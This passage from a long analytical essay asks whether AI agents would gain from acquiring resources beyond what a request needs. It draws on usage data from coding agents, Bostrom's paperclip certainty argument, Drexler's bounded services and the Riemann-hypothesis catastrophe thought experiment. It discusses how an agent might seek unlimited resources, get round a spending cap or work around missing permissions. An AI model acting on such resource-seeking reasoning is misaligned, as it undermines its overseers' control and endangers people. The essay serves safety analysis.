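To see whether requests were growing, Johnston and colleagues used a small language model to estimate how many minutes of hands-on work the job in each Codex conversation would have taken an experienced human without AI, excluding waiting time. The sample was 0.1% of personal accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

In December 2025, 35.4% of these users sent at least one prompt asking for work that would have taken a person an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2% did. The share who asked for work that would have taken more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6% over the same period.

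The team checked the estimates against 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. The estimated times correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. This suggests that the estimates separate easy problems from hard ones. But competition problems are self-contained puzzles that the best solvers finish quickly, so the check provides little evidence about estimates for jobs that last a day. An estimate that a particular task would take nine hours rather than five is less reliable than the direction of the trend.

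The figures also count users rather than prompts, so they can rise when each user sends more prompts, even if the mix of prompts stays the same. Comparing the two thresholds helps test how much this matters. If all users behaved alike and only the number of prompts changed, each user would have to send about 2.8 times as many prompts to raise the one-hour share from 35.4% to 70.2%. The same increase would raise the eight-hour share from 2.1% to only about 6%, far below the 25.6% that the study found. Very long jobs must therefore have become more common among the prompts themselves, unless users differ from one another in some way that this simple calculation leaves out.

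Requests for eight-hour jobs could still be rare. If a user who sends 100 prompts a month has a 25.6% chance of requesting at least one such job, then only about three prompts in a thousand ask for one. That would fit the pattern on the agent platform, which had many small requests and a few very large ones. But counting every prompt as a separate request makes requests look smaller than they are. The first message in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work. Users seem to begin with the main job and then send corrections, which belong to the same request.

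Claude Code's longest turns also grew. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes by the time Anthropic published the figures in February. The company suggests that the drop may reflect a changed mix of users, since the number of new users doubled between January and mid-February, and a return from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, and the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The typical request therefore did not become longer, at least in this product over these months.

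Running time may understate the change, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner. Anthropic's June study instead estimates what the work in each session would have cost on a freelance marketplace. By that measure, the value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total, while deploying and running software, analysing data and writing documents took up a larger share. Anthropic describes the prices as coarse and uses them mainly for comparisons over time. A freelance price is still a better measure of a request's worth than running time, although it reflects the cost of the labour rather than what the customer gains from the result.

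The most recent figures cover OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median member of its research organisation used agents for work worth more than $600 a day at the prices outside customers pay, and that the 90th percentile was over $7,000. A follow-up report in November put the median for October at $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. The median's rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months is two doublings, which matches Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

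Higher spending does not necessarily mean longer tasks. In mid-August, OpenAI's research agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. In October the average was 5.7 per researcher, so running time less than doubled while median spending roughly quadrupled. Comparing an average with a median is imprecise, but it suggests that each hour of agent work became more expensive, perhaps because researchers used costlier models or had the agents generate more text per hour. Researchers also ran more agents at the same time. In the November report, over two thirds of them averaged a daily peak of at least four agents.

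### Long work and large needs

Running time, tokens and spending all measure what a system used. When a request succeeds, these figures set an upper limit on what it needed, so an agent that completes a job with a million tokens might have needed only half as many. But the value of extra power depends on whether a larger allowance would have produced a better result, which these figures don't measure.

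The time a request takes can be a poor measure of how much an agent could gain from more money. Renaming a variable across a huge body of code and rerunning every test may take hours, but the agent needs only access to the code, which it already has. Among nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, Anthropic found a group that traded cryptocurrency for profit with little human direction, though it could not tell whether the trades were real. A single trade takes seconds but could use almost any amount of money, and as long as the returns hold up, an agent with twice the capital makes twice the profit. A dataset that ranks requests by running time would still put the renaming job above the trade.

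More computing clearly helps AI research, and an event reported by OpenAI shows how much its researchers want it. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing assigned to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers soon found other uses for the freed computing, and a 17.2% rise in computing for other models made up for about 85% of the drop. Extra computing would be valuable almost without limit to an agent asked to "make our models better".

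But people seldom make that request of an agent. OpenAI's researchers had their agents write code, watch training runs and fix technical problems, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. An agent finding out why a run crashed needs the log files, and a thousand more processors would not help it. A project may be short of computing power even when the agent has enough for each request within it. As long as people divide large projects into small requests, an ambitious organisation can give its agents modest goals. This would change if people began to hand over whole projects, and the growth in eight-hour jobs is a step in that direction.

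The usage studies contain one direct sign that agents sometimes lack something they need in everyday work. When Claude Code stopped without an interruption from the user, 12% of the time it did so to ask for missing credentials, tokens or access. The missing item was probably something specific, such as a database password. The statistic leaves out cases in which an agent worked around a missing permission, because then it would not have stopped. It also covers only what the agent needed to continue, so it doesn't show whether wider access would have helped further.

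A study could measure resource need properly by running each request in a representative sample several times, with different amounts of money, computing and access, and comparing the results. For the train ticket, the results would improve until the agent could afford the fare and then stay level. For research into a disease, they might keep improving well beyond any budget tested. None of these usage studies does this, and tests of whether models seek resources measure the models' behaviour rather than what the requests need. Estimates of resource need therefore depend on judgement about what each kind of request involves, with the usage figures as a rough guide to how common each kind is.

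### Requests missing from the data

People tend to ask for what they expect to get. Someone who has seen an agent fail at a two-day job will give it a two-hour job next time, and almost nobody seriously asks a chatbot to cure a disease. In OpenAI's November figures, agents completed 46% of delegated jobs that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For jobs of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which jobs to delegate. If so, people's requests depend on what agents can do and will change as agents improve.

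There were signs early in 2026 that users asked for less than the models could do. The research group METR had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but 99.9% of Claude Code turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing these numbers directly, because the first measures human working time on a test and the second measures how long the agent runs with a user who can interrupt it. It still concludes that users gave the models less freedom than the models could have handled. Its data also suggest that users can grant more freedom as they gain experience, even without a new model. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

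Cost has a similar effect. OpenAI's staff have no limit on how much they use its agents, and Johnston and colleagues treat them as a preview of what others might do if the obstacles disappeared, though they stress that OpenAI is not a typical organisation. Its employees know the models well, share methods and often work on tasks closely related to them. Cheap agents would probably lead other people to ask for more, but a law firm or a travel agency would not necessarily ask for the same things as an AI laboratory. A request distribution modelled on OpenAI's researchers would contain far too much AI research.

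The studies also exclude some requests, often unusual ones. To protect privacy, Anthropic groups similar actions and drops any group with too few customers or too few distinct actions, so an ambitious project that only three customers were pursuing would be left out. Before sharing conversations with Shao and colleagues, the company removed those that broke its usage policies, which were fewer than 5% of the total. Any requests for help with defrauding investors or taking over other people's computers would probably have been among them. Anthropic's June study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which programs run the agent with nobody in the conversation, although this is a substantial share of the agent's activity.

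Such gaps hardly affect estimates of the typical request, because removing a few per cent of unusual cases barely moves the median. They can change the average a lot, however, if single cases can be enormous. Suppose 999,999 requests are worth 1 each and one is worth a million. The large request makes up about half of the total, and a study that dropped it for privacy reasons would report an average of 1 instead of about 2. Even a complete two-week record could easily miss a request that arrives once a year.

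## Does power lose its value when most requests are small?

Records of use can show how often people make large requests, but the value of extra power also depends on how much more an agent could achieve with it. A simple model connects the two. Give every request a resource need *c* and a worth *v*. An agent that holds *x* units of a resource, such as money or computing power, fulfils the request if *x* is at least *c*, and otherwise achieves nothing. On average it achieves

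E[v · 1(c ≤ x)]

where 1(c ≤ x) is 1 if the agent has enough and 0 if it doesn't.

The expression is exactly the POWER of holding *x* units in a simple environment where the agent can fulfil a request in one step, receives *v* at every step from then on and can't obtain more resources later. The model leaves out partial success, and the agent has to choose *x* before it knows which request will come next.

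Suppose an agent gets 1,000 requests, each worth 1. Of these, 990 need 1 unit, 9 need 100 units and 1 needs 10,000 units. Each unit the agent holds reduces the total value by 0.0001 per request.

| Units held | Requests fulfilled | Cost per request | Average result after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.0001 | 0.9899 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.9890 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

Going from 1 unit to 100 adds 0.009 and subtracts 0.0099, a net loss. Going on to 10,000 adds another 0.001 and subtracts 0.99. Formal power is still higher for larger holdings, since they fulfil more requests, but ten thousand times the resources raise it only from 0.99 to 1. In the two-room environment with uniformly drawn rewards, a second place to stay raised it from ½ to ⅔.

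Requests in this example need almost 12 units on average, because the largest request accounts for most of the total. Yet an agent with 12 units fulfils no more requests than an agent with 1. Total or average consumption, which most usage studies measure, is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent would gain by holding more resources.

The result depends on the price of a unit. Moving from 1 unit to 100 would be worthwhile if a unit cost less than 1/11,000, which is only slightly below the price in the example. Moving from 100 to 10,000 would be worthwhile only if a unit cost less than about one ten-millionth. The result also depends on every request being worth the same, and it would reverse if the biggest request were worth enough.

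Small requests do much less to weaken an agent's reason to keep its first unit. The agent cannot fulfil any request without that unit, so the unit is worth 0.99. An assistant halfway through buying a ticket has a strong reason to keep its access to the booking site and to stay switched on until it has paid. The objection applies to resources beyond what the job requires, and to what the agent does after the job is finished.

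### Idle resources and narrow tools

People who make this objection often conflate two facts about requests, that most need few resources and that most are alike. Extra resources sit idle when requests are small, as in the example. Similarity between requests instead makes specialised tools nearly as good as general ones.

Suppose an agent can have access to either one source of information or a hundred, each covering a different subject, and every request needs just one source. If 90% of requests are about train times and the rest are spread evenly over the other 99 subjects, a timetable alone fulfils 90% of requests, and access to all the sources adds 10 percentage points. If requests are spread evenly over all hundred subjects, one source fulfils 1% of them, and full access adds 99 points. The requests are the same size in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much they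 cluster on one subject.

Clustering gives little protection on its own, because similar requests can all be enormous. An agent that only forecasts the weather could make good use of a supercomputer, which is also useful for nearly everything else. By contrast, an office assistant with small but varied jobs may benefit from access to dozens of systems while needing only a few dollars. So if the worry is that agents will accumulate money or computing power, the small size of requests matters far more than their similarity. Similarity matters more for access, but even narrow access, such as the password to a hospital's records, can be dangerous.

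### Tasks with limits

Eric Drexler's *Reframing superintelligence* (2019) bases a general account of advanced AI on limited tasks. Studies of superintelligence had usually imagined a mind that pursues a goal as rationally as possible, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Drexler started instead from how people produce AI systems, through research and development, and from what the systems do, which is mostly provide services by performing tasks. In a 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described current systems as doing roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

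LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of AI risk, defines an AI service in Drexler's sense as one that does a limited job with limited time and resources, unlike an agent that pursues open-ended goals and never has to finish. Many services together could still outperform people across a wide range of work, so the account does not depend on AI remaining weak.

Drexler's case can be read as a description or as a recommendation. The description is a claim about *c*, that real tasks have an end and finite resources are enough to reach it. The recommendation is about *x*, and says that whoever commissions a task should also decide how much the system may use. The recommendation is more useful for safety because it can still apply when the description is wrong. For example, a system with an allowance of 10 units will not fulfil a request that needs 10,000.

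A task can have limits without being small, though. Designing a vaccine against one virus has a clear end, but it might need the 10,000 units. The description also doesn't cover what happens when a customer commissions an open-ended series of limited tasks towards an aim that has no end, such as making a company grow.

A general model can fill a narrow role, often with just a prompt or some extra training. The spread of large language models therefore need not count against the account, even though one model now does work that could have gone to a thousand specialised systems. The short coding sessions and brief errands in the usage studies fit the description well. Day-long jobs, which are becoming more common, fit it less well, although they are still limited in time.

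### Buying more certainty

Even a very small request might lead an agent to use unlimited resources. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent can't be completely sure that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. It can use extra resources to test the clips, replace any that are faulty, and test them all again. Each round helps far less than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will keep testing, and acquire more resources to do so, as long as no other action has higher expected utility.

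The agent's goal is limited in that 32 good paperclips fully satisfy it, but it isn't limited in Drexler's sense, because nothing restricts the time or resources the agent may spend on them.

The need-and-worth model rules this behaviour out by assumption, because a request that needs 1 unit is certain to succeed with 1 unit. To allow for doubt, suppose instead that a request worth 1 fails with probability 0.01/*x*, where *x* is at least 1, and that each unit costs *k*. The expected result after cost is

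1 − 0.01/x − kx

One more unit reduces the risk of failure by roughly 0.01/*x*², so the agent should stop when this equals *k*. The best amount is therefore

x = √(0.01/k)

At *k* = 0.0001, the agent should buy ten units. Its risk of failure is then 0.001 and it has spent 0.001, so its expected result is 0.998. If it bought 1 unit or 100, its expected result would be 0.9899.

When the price falls by a factor of 100, the best amount to buy grows by a factor of 10. This amount grows without limit as the price *k* approaches zero, and if resources are free, there is always a reason to take more. How fast it grows depends on how resources reduce risk. The last column of the table assumes the risk starts at 1% and each unit provides a check that removes 90% of the remaining risk.

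| Cost per unit | Best purchase if the risk is 0.01/x | Risk left by that purchase | Best number of checks if each removes 90% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 6 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 8 |

Under the second rule, resources have to become a million times cheaper before the agent goes from two checks to eight. Each rule is plausible for some risks. A few independent checks of a ticket's date and destination would remove nearly all doubt about them. Protecting the journey against a strike, a flood or a war would take more and more resources for less and less benefit.

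Uncertainty about success can also add to the effect of rare large requests. In the example with 1,000 requests, suppose that each of the 990 small ones fails with probability 0.01/*x*, and that the nine middle-sized ones succeed 99% of the time once the agent has 100 units. After costs, an agent with 10 units now averages 0.9880 and an agent with 100 averages 0.9888. The original result was close, and the extra certainty on the small requests is just enough to make the 100 units now worth buying. The 10,000 units are still a very bad purchase.

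Bostrom's argument shows that an agent's demand for resources can be unlimited, but not that it is strong. An agent with ten units could gain at most 0.001 from all the other resources in the world. A small risk of ruining the job would be enough to deter the agent from seeking them, as in Tarsney's interiority result. Even a slight preference matters if acting on it has no drawback, so the conclusion depends on whether seeking more resources always has one.

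### What makes resources costly

In Bostrom's paperclip example, the agent gathers resources without limit provided there is "no relevant cost to the agent" in doing so. Today's agents usually do face such a cost, though each source of it is absent in some cases.

Preparing for a task with a deadline uses up limited time, and it is pointless once the deadline has passed. If a customer needs a ticket for the 9:15 train, nothing the agent does at 9:20 can change whether the request succeeded. Bostrom notes elsewhere in the paper that information has no value if it will never affect a decision, so there is no value in testing a ticket that nobody can use any longer. The order for 32 paperclips has no deadline, so the agent can always replace a faulty clip and always has a use for another test. However, a deadline does little to restrain an agent that can acquire a great deal very quickly.

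Budgets work differently. A person who wants a $60 ticket won't pay $100 to have it checked, and an agent won't either if its reward function counts the money. But an agent has no reason to save computing time that its owner pays for, or electricity that raises a neighbour's bills, unless its goal includes those costs. A spending cap on an account can still hold back an agent that ignores the costs, but that agent would benefit from getting round the cap, whereas an agent whose goal counts them has no reason to exceed the budget.

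Discounting makes a result worth less the later it arrives. Suppose a purchase would succeed 99% of the time if the agent made it now, and one step of checking would make success certain. Buying now is worth 0.99 of the full value, and checking first is worth γ of it, where γ is the discount rate. Checking first is better only if γ is above 0.99, so an agent with a γ of 0.9 would buy immediately and one with a γ of 0.999 would check first. Discounting doesn't penalise tests done after the purchase, because they don't delay it, and the same is true of tests by the agent with 32 finished paperclips.

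Discounting the future does not necessarily stop an agent from expanding forever. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts future resources exponentially and can expand no faster than light. The present value of later gains shrinks towards zero, but the present value of the resources needed to obtain them shrinks by the same factor, so an expansion that is worth continuing today remains worth continuing. However, an agent that discounts the future heavily may never make the initial investment.

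People can also put limits in the request itself, such as spending no more than $60, finishing by noon, and then stopping. A limit on total resources is especially effective against the certainty argument if it includes the resources used for checking, because running another test past the limit would violate the request instead of making success more likely. But a limit covers only what it mentions. An agent with a spending cap may still use as much computing power as it can find, and few people who ask for a train ticket think to mention computing power.

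Finally, other people and other agents make resources harder to get by owning and defending them. Bostrom accepts that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily or that competes with agents of similar power. His main concern is a superintelligent agent without serious rivals. Such an agent might send out self-reproducing spacecraft and have to build and launch only the first one. After that, resources would be so easy to get that even an agent that cared about only one small region of space would have reason to collect them, for example to build stronger defences around that region.

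The certainty argument is weak for an assistant that pays for its computing and works among people who can stop it, but much stronger for an agent that can take what it likes with almost no expense or risk. Changing the mix of requests does little to weaken the argument for such an agent, because it applies to nearly any request that might fail.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A long-standing thought experiment describes a harmless request with disastrous results. Someone asks an AI system to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. To get enough computing power, the system converts the Earth, or the whole solar system, into computers, killing humanity. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces the idea to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts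 Institute of Technology (MIT). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that Bostrom used a version of it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The timeline in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. The work therefore took about six weeks, and it did not use up the solar system's resources.

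Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has disclosed how much computing the search for the proof used. In *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Grey Enlightenment guesses that it used at least 1,000 times as much as the blogger's own, much smaller mathematical project. That project cost $1,300, so the guess implies at least $1.3 million at the same prices. Two other efforts give some idea of the scale.

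One was an earlier attempt at the same problem, the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to work on the hypothesis, and that Claude had failed to solve it but had improved on a partial result. The hypothesis holds that all the relevant zeros lie on a particular line, and Claude raised the share that provably do from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model produced 31 million tokens of output. It tried 650 ideas that didn't work, then coordinated about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model working on separate parts of a job.

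The November proof must have taken much more. If Claude wrote all 17 million lines and they average ten tokens each, the finished text alone is more than five times the output of the August attempt, not counting drafts and failed attempts.

The other was OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion output tokens on it in 88 hours, and about 300 billion across all the problems they attempted. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, priced the total at $15 million at OpenAI's public rates, so the share for Navier–Stokes would be about $6.5 million. If the Riemann hypothesis took a thousand times as much, it would cost $6.5 billion, far less than the value of a planet's resources.

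People may also have spent more on a success than they needed to. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument greatly. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a 940-page draft of a different proof, written without AI, although he says it is far from ready.

The amount of computing needed also depends heavily on the method. Shortly before the proof appeared, theHigherGeometer (2026) described in a Mastodon post a project that had formally confirmed the hypothesis for all zeros up to a height of 100 million. This took more than 240,000 hours of processor time on a supercomputer. Anyone trying to settle the question this way could use any amount of computing, since there are always more zeros to check.

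A proof covers every case at once. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the fastest independent program checked the finished proof in under four minutes on 64 processor threads, or about three and a half hours of work for a single thread, using about 50 gigabytes of memory. The comparison leaves out the effort of finding the proof, but it shows how an agent with a better idea can need far fewer resources for the same request.

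Greater ability therefore has opposing effects on the value of extra resources. A more capable agent needs fewer resources for any given request, so extra ones are more likely to sit idle. But it may also obtain resources more easily, which increases the amount worth acquiring to be more certain of success, and people will ask it to do harder things.

The checking of the proof is a small real example of working to become certain and then stopping. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria: the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves that exact statement, and independent checking programs accept it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several different programs accepted the proof. A day after the proof's release, the communities declared full confidence in it.

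More tests were still possible. In Sutherland's checks, for instance, five of the 175,187 files exceeded one program's default limit on computing steps and passed only after a rerun with a higher limit. An agent like Bostrom's could have kept writing new checking programs and running them on new machines. The mathematicians had a standard for when the evidence was good enough, and they had other things to do. A request can include such a standard, which removes any reason to seek confidence beyond it. However, an agent that cares only about meeting the standard could still keep testing whether it had met it.

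The case shows that an extremely ambitious request may not require extremely large resources. Nobody could have known this about the Riemann hypothesis in 2014, and an agent that receives a hard request today will often be just as uncertain. If it can't tell whether a problem needs 100 units or 10 billion, more resources always add something to its chance of success. The possible gain is also much larger than for a train ticket. If the risk of failure is 1/*x* instead of 0.01/*x*, so that a single unit gives the agent no chance of success, the best amount to buy at a price of 0.0001 per unit rises from 10 units to 100.

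The case does not show what an optimiser without constraints would do with the same request. Claude did not face the choice in Minsky's story, because it was responding to a long series of requests from a person, on computers that belonged to its developer. Alpöge guided the work, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, attributes the proof to "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. Minsky's machine has a single goal, decides for itself how much computing to use and gives no weight to anything it destroys. Far less than a planet's resources can be enough for a proof, but such a machine has no reason to stop there, because a second planet full of computers might still find an error in it.

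Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, took the proof as bad news. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can test reliably, including improving AI. His concern is about ability rather than the need for resources, so it would stand no matter how little computing the proof took. But it bears on the certainty argument, because an AI system that gets much better at everything testable may also get much better at obtaining computers cheaply.

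## Can rare ambitious requests dominate the average?

In the example with 1,000 requests, one unit of resources was enough because every request was worth the same. But someone who wants a cure for a disease presumably cares more about the result than someone who wants to know when a train leaves. Suppose 990 requests still need 1 unit each, 9 need 100 each and 1 needs 10,000, but the larger requests are now worth more.

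| Worth of a request | Total worth | Share from the largest request | Best holding if a unit costs 0.0001 per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, whatever it needs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 unit |
| Square root of its need | 1,180 | 8.5% | 100 units |
| Equal to its need | 11,890 | 84% | 10,000 units |

In the last row, the formal power of holding 10,000 units is 11.89, twelve times that of holding one unit. When every request was worth 1, the same increase in resources raised formal power by only 1%. The frequency and size of the requests are the same in both cases.

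Ambitious requests therefore have to be valuable enough for their rarity. Going from 100 units to 10,000 costs another 0.99 per request and lets the agent fulfil one more request in every 1,000, so that request must be worth more than 990. In general, extra resources pay for themselves when

frequency × worth > price per unit × extra units

where the frequency is that of the requests the extra units make possible.

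A request's share of the total does not by itself determine whether preparing for it is worthwhile. In the last row, the largest request makes up 84% of the total at any unit price, but preparing for it is not worthwhile if the unit price is above about 1/990. In the middle row, the largest request makes up 8.5% of the total, and preparing for it is worthwhile if the unit price is below 1/99,000.

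### A formula for the tail

Real requests come in many more than three sizes. In a common model for very unequal quantities, the Pareto distribution, the share of requests needing more than *c* units is c^(−α), where *c* is at least 1. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, one request in 10,000 needs more than 100 units, and if α is 1, one in 100 does.

Suppose also that the average worth of requests with need *c* is c^β. The three rows of the table correspond to a β of 0, ½ and 1. As long as β is smaller than α, adding up the worth of all requests that need more than *c* units gives c^(β − α) of the total. The most demanding fraction *p* of requests are those that need more than p^(−1/α), so their share of all worth is

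p^(1 − β/α)

When β = 1, this is the formula that *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives for the share of wealth held by the richest people. The exponent in that paper is larger by one because it describes the density of the distribution.

The same assumptions determine how much an agent should hold. If it holds *x* units, one more unit lets it fulfil a further fraction αx^(−α − 1) of requests, each worth x^β. The agent should stop when the value of that extra unit, αx^(β − α − 1), equals its price *k*, at x = (α/k)^(1/(1 + α − β)). The table uses *k* = 0.0001.

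| Worth of a request | Top 1%'s share, α = 1.5 | Top 1%'s share, α = 1.1 | Best holding, α = 1.5 | Best holding, α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all (β = 0) | 1% | 1% | 47 | 84 |
| Square root of need (β = ½) | 5% | 8% | 120 | 340 |
| Equal to need (β = 1) | 22% | 66% | 610 | 4,700 |

The reply is most persuasive in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. There, only about one request in 2,000 needs more than 1,000 units, but the agent does best on average with 4,700 units. This depends heavily on worth growing as fast as need, as the first two rows show. If worth grows only as the square root of need, the top 1% of requests provide 8% of the total, even with the heavier tail.

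Values of α this low do occur. According to *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025), the rule that 20% of people hold 80% of the wealth is true only for one exponent, which works out to about 1.16. *Power laws* puts the exponent for the largest American fortunes in 2003 at about 1.1 in the convention used here.

No study has measured α for the resource needs of requests to AI systems. Data from the agent platform that Zheng and colleagues studied can provide a rough illustration if we pretend that the number of model calls in a session measures both its resource needs and its worth. The share of calls made by the largest 5% of sessions fits an α of 1.24, and the share made by the largest 10% fits 1.20. Text was even more concentrated than calls. One group of 14.3% of sessions accounted for 86.0% of the text the models wrote and 92.3% of the new text they read, which implies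 an α below 1.1.

But the curve fits the same data badly at the very top. With an α of 1.2, the largest 1% of sessions would make 46% of the calls. Their real share is between 20% and 31%. It can't exceed 31%, because the top 5% of sessions made only 56.1% of the calls, and those between the 95th and 99th percentiles made at least 76 calls each. The platform's sessions are unequal mainly because most are tiny, and less because a few are extremely large. *Power laws* warns that a power law is only one of several possible models for such data. The sizes of forest fires, for instance, span six orders of magnitude but may follow a power law only up to a cutoff.

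Records of use are also least informative about the requests that the reply depends on. If α is 1.1 and worth equals need, the most demanding one-millionth of requests account for 28% of all worth, but a record of a million requests would contain about one of them. If α is 1.5, they account for 1%. These two values of α have very different consequences for formal power, but a study that used only the largest cases would need an enormous sample to tell them apart.

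### Averages without a limit

If β is at least α, the average has no finite value. A sample of requests still has an average, but it jumps whenever a larger request arrives and never settles as the sample grows. *Power laws* lists the intensity of wars, measured by battle deaths relative to population, as having an exponent in this range, about 0.8 in the convention used here.

Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by defining POWER only for distributions whose rewards have an upper and a lower limit. This guarantees that the average exists, but the upper limit can then determine the answer. Suppose α is 0.8 and worth equals need. The average worth is about 59 if the largest possible request needs a million units, and about 1,000 if it needs a trillion. Typical requests are the same in both cases, and almost nobody would ever see a request near either maximum.

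Limiting the size of rewards doesn't make requests equal either. If every reward in the first example is divided by 10,000, they all fit between 0 and 1, but the largest request still provides 84% of the total when worth equals need.

Discounting can reduce the influence of large requests more effectively. If a request takes *T* steps to complete, its weight in POWER shrinks by a factor of γ^T. Suppose the units are steps of work, worth equals need, and γ is 0.999. The request that needs 10,000 steps is then worth about 0.45 at the start, less than a single small request, and its share of the total drops from 84% to under 0.1%. Discounting has this effect only when large requests take a long time. An agent that can finish sooner by using more computers loses less to discounting, which gives it another use for the computers.

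### A detour for most requests

Two people can correctly reach different conclusions about the same agent if one counts requests and the other averages their results. When worth equals need and a unit costs 0.0001, holding 10,000 units costs 1 per request, which cancels the benefit of each of the 990 small requests. Holding that many is best for only one request in 1,000. Raising the holding from one unit to 10,000 lowers the median result from 0.9999 to 0 but raises the average from 0.99 to 10.89.

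Turner and colleagues describe optimality probability as a measure of "median" optimal value, whereas POWER depends on the mean. In their small environment where the two measures disagree, the agent can reach three places to settle from the more powerful state, but only two of them from the other state. Going through the more powerful state is a detour, but it is the only way to reach the third place when that one is best. Rewards in this environment are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the mean and the median can disagree even without a heavy tail, although a heavy tail makes the possible disagreement much larger.

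The objection from small requests is strongest as a claim about the median request. For nearly every request people make, an agent would do worse by stopping to gather resources it does not need. The reply is that, even so, a few ambitious requests could benefit enough from extra resources to make gathering them worthwhile on average. This reply applies to an agent that chooses its resources before it knows the request, and much less to one that has already been asked to buy a train ticket.

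### Adding up different people's requests

Averaging across requests requires scoring them on a common scale. Scoring success on one request as 10,000 instead of 1 multiplies that request's weight in POWER by 10,000, but the best way for an agent to fulfil it stays the same, so we can't infer which score was used from observing how the agent best fulfils that request.

Adding a constant to a reward function, by comparison, raises the POWER of every state by the same amount, so the ranking of states doesn't change. Only the multiplier can affect the ranking, and each request has its own. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) notes that numerical scales of value always leave both the multiplier and the constant open. In that paper, a single theory of moral value ranks all the outcomes, so changing the multiplier rescales every value equally and leaves all comparisons unchanged, but a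 thousand users have no such shared theory.

One solution is to rescale the utilities for each request so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. Tarsney confines utilities to this range, which is harmless there because the results concern which position a given agent prefers and never add one agent's utility to another's. But using this scale to average over requests assumes away the reply that rare ambitious requests can dominate the average. Curing a disease and finding a departure time are then each worth 1, so the rare request is weighted only by its frequency.

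The reply gains support from the fact that people and companies pay far more for a new drug than for a train time. Arguably, a request's worth must even rise with the resources it needs, since nobody would knowingly pay more for those resources than the request is worth. But this sets only a minimum. At 0.0001 per unit, the request that needs 10,000 units has to be worth at least 1, which is no more than a small request is worth in the example. To justify holding the resources permanently, it has to be worth 990. The price of a large project is therefore a poor guide to how its worth compares with that of a cheap errand, which may be worth thousands of times what it costs.

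Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so a rich company's wish for a slightly better advertisement can outweigh a poor patient's wish for a diagnosis. This measure leaves out most of the benefit and harm to other people, which may be the largest part of what an ambitious request is worth.

If requests are measured by how much they benefit people, a cure that helps a million patients might count a million times as much as a treatment that helps one. This favours the reply in some fields, particularly medicine. But a request's benefit is only loosely related to the resources it needs, as the high-stakes legal and financial conversations suggested. An answer that takes one unit may save the life of a user who asks whether a chest pain needs an ambulance. If one of the 990 small requests is worth 10,000 instead of 1, the largest request's share falls from 84% to 46%. Such cases make it more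 important for the agent to keep its first unit, but don't make its ten-thousandth more valuable.

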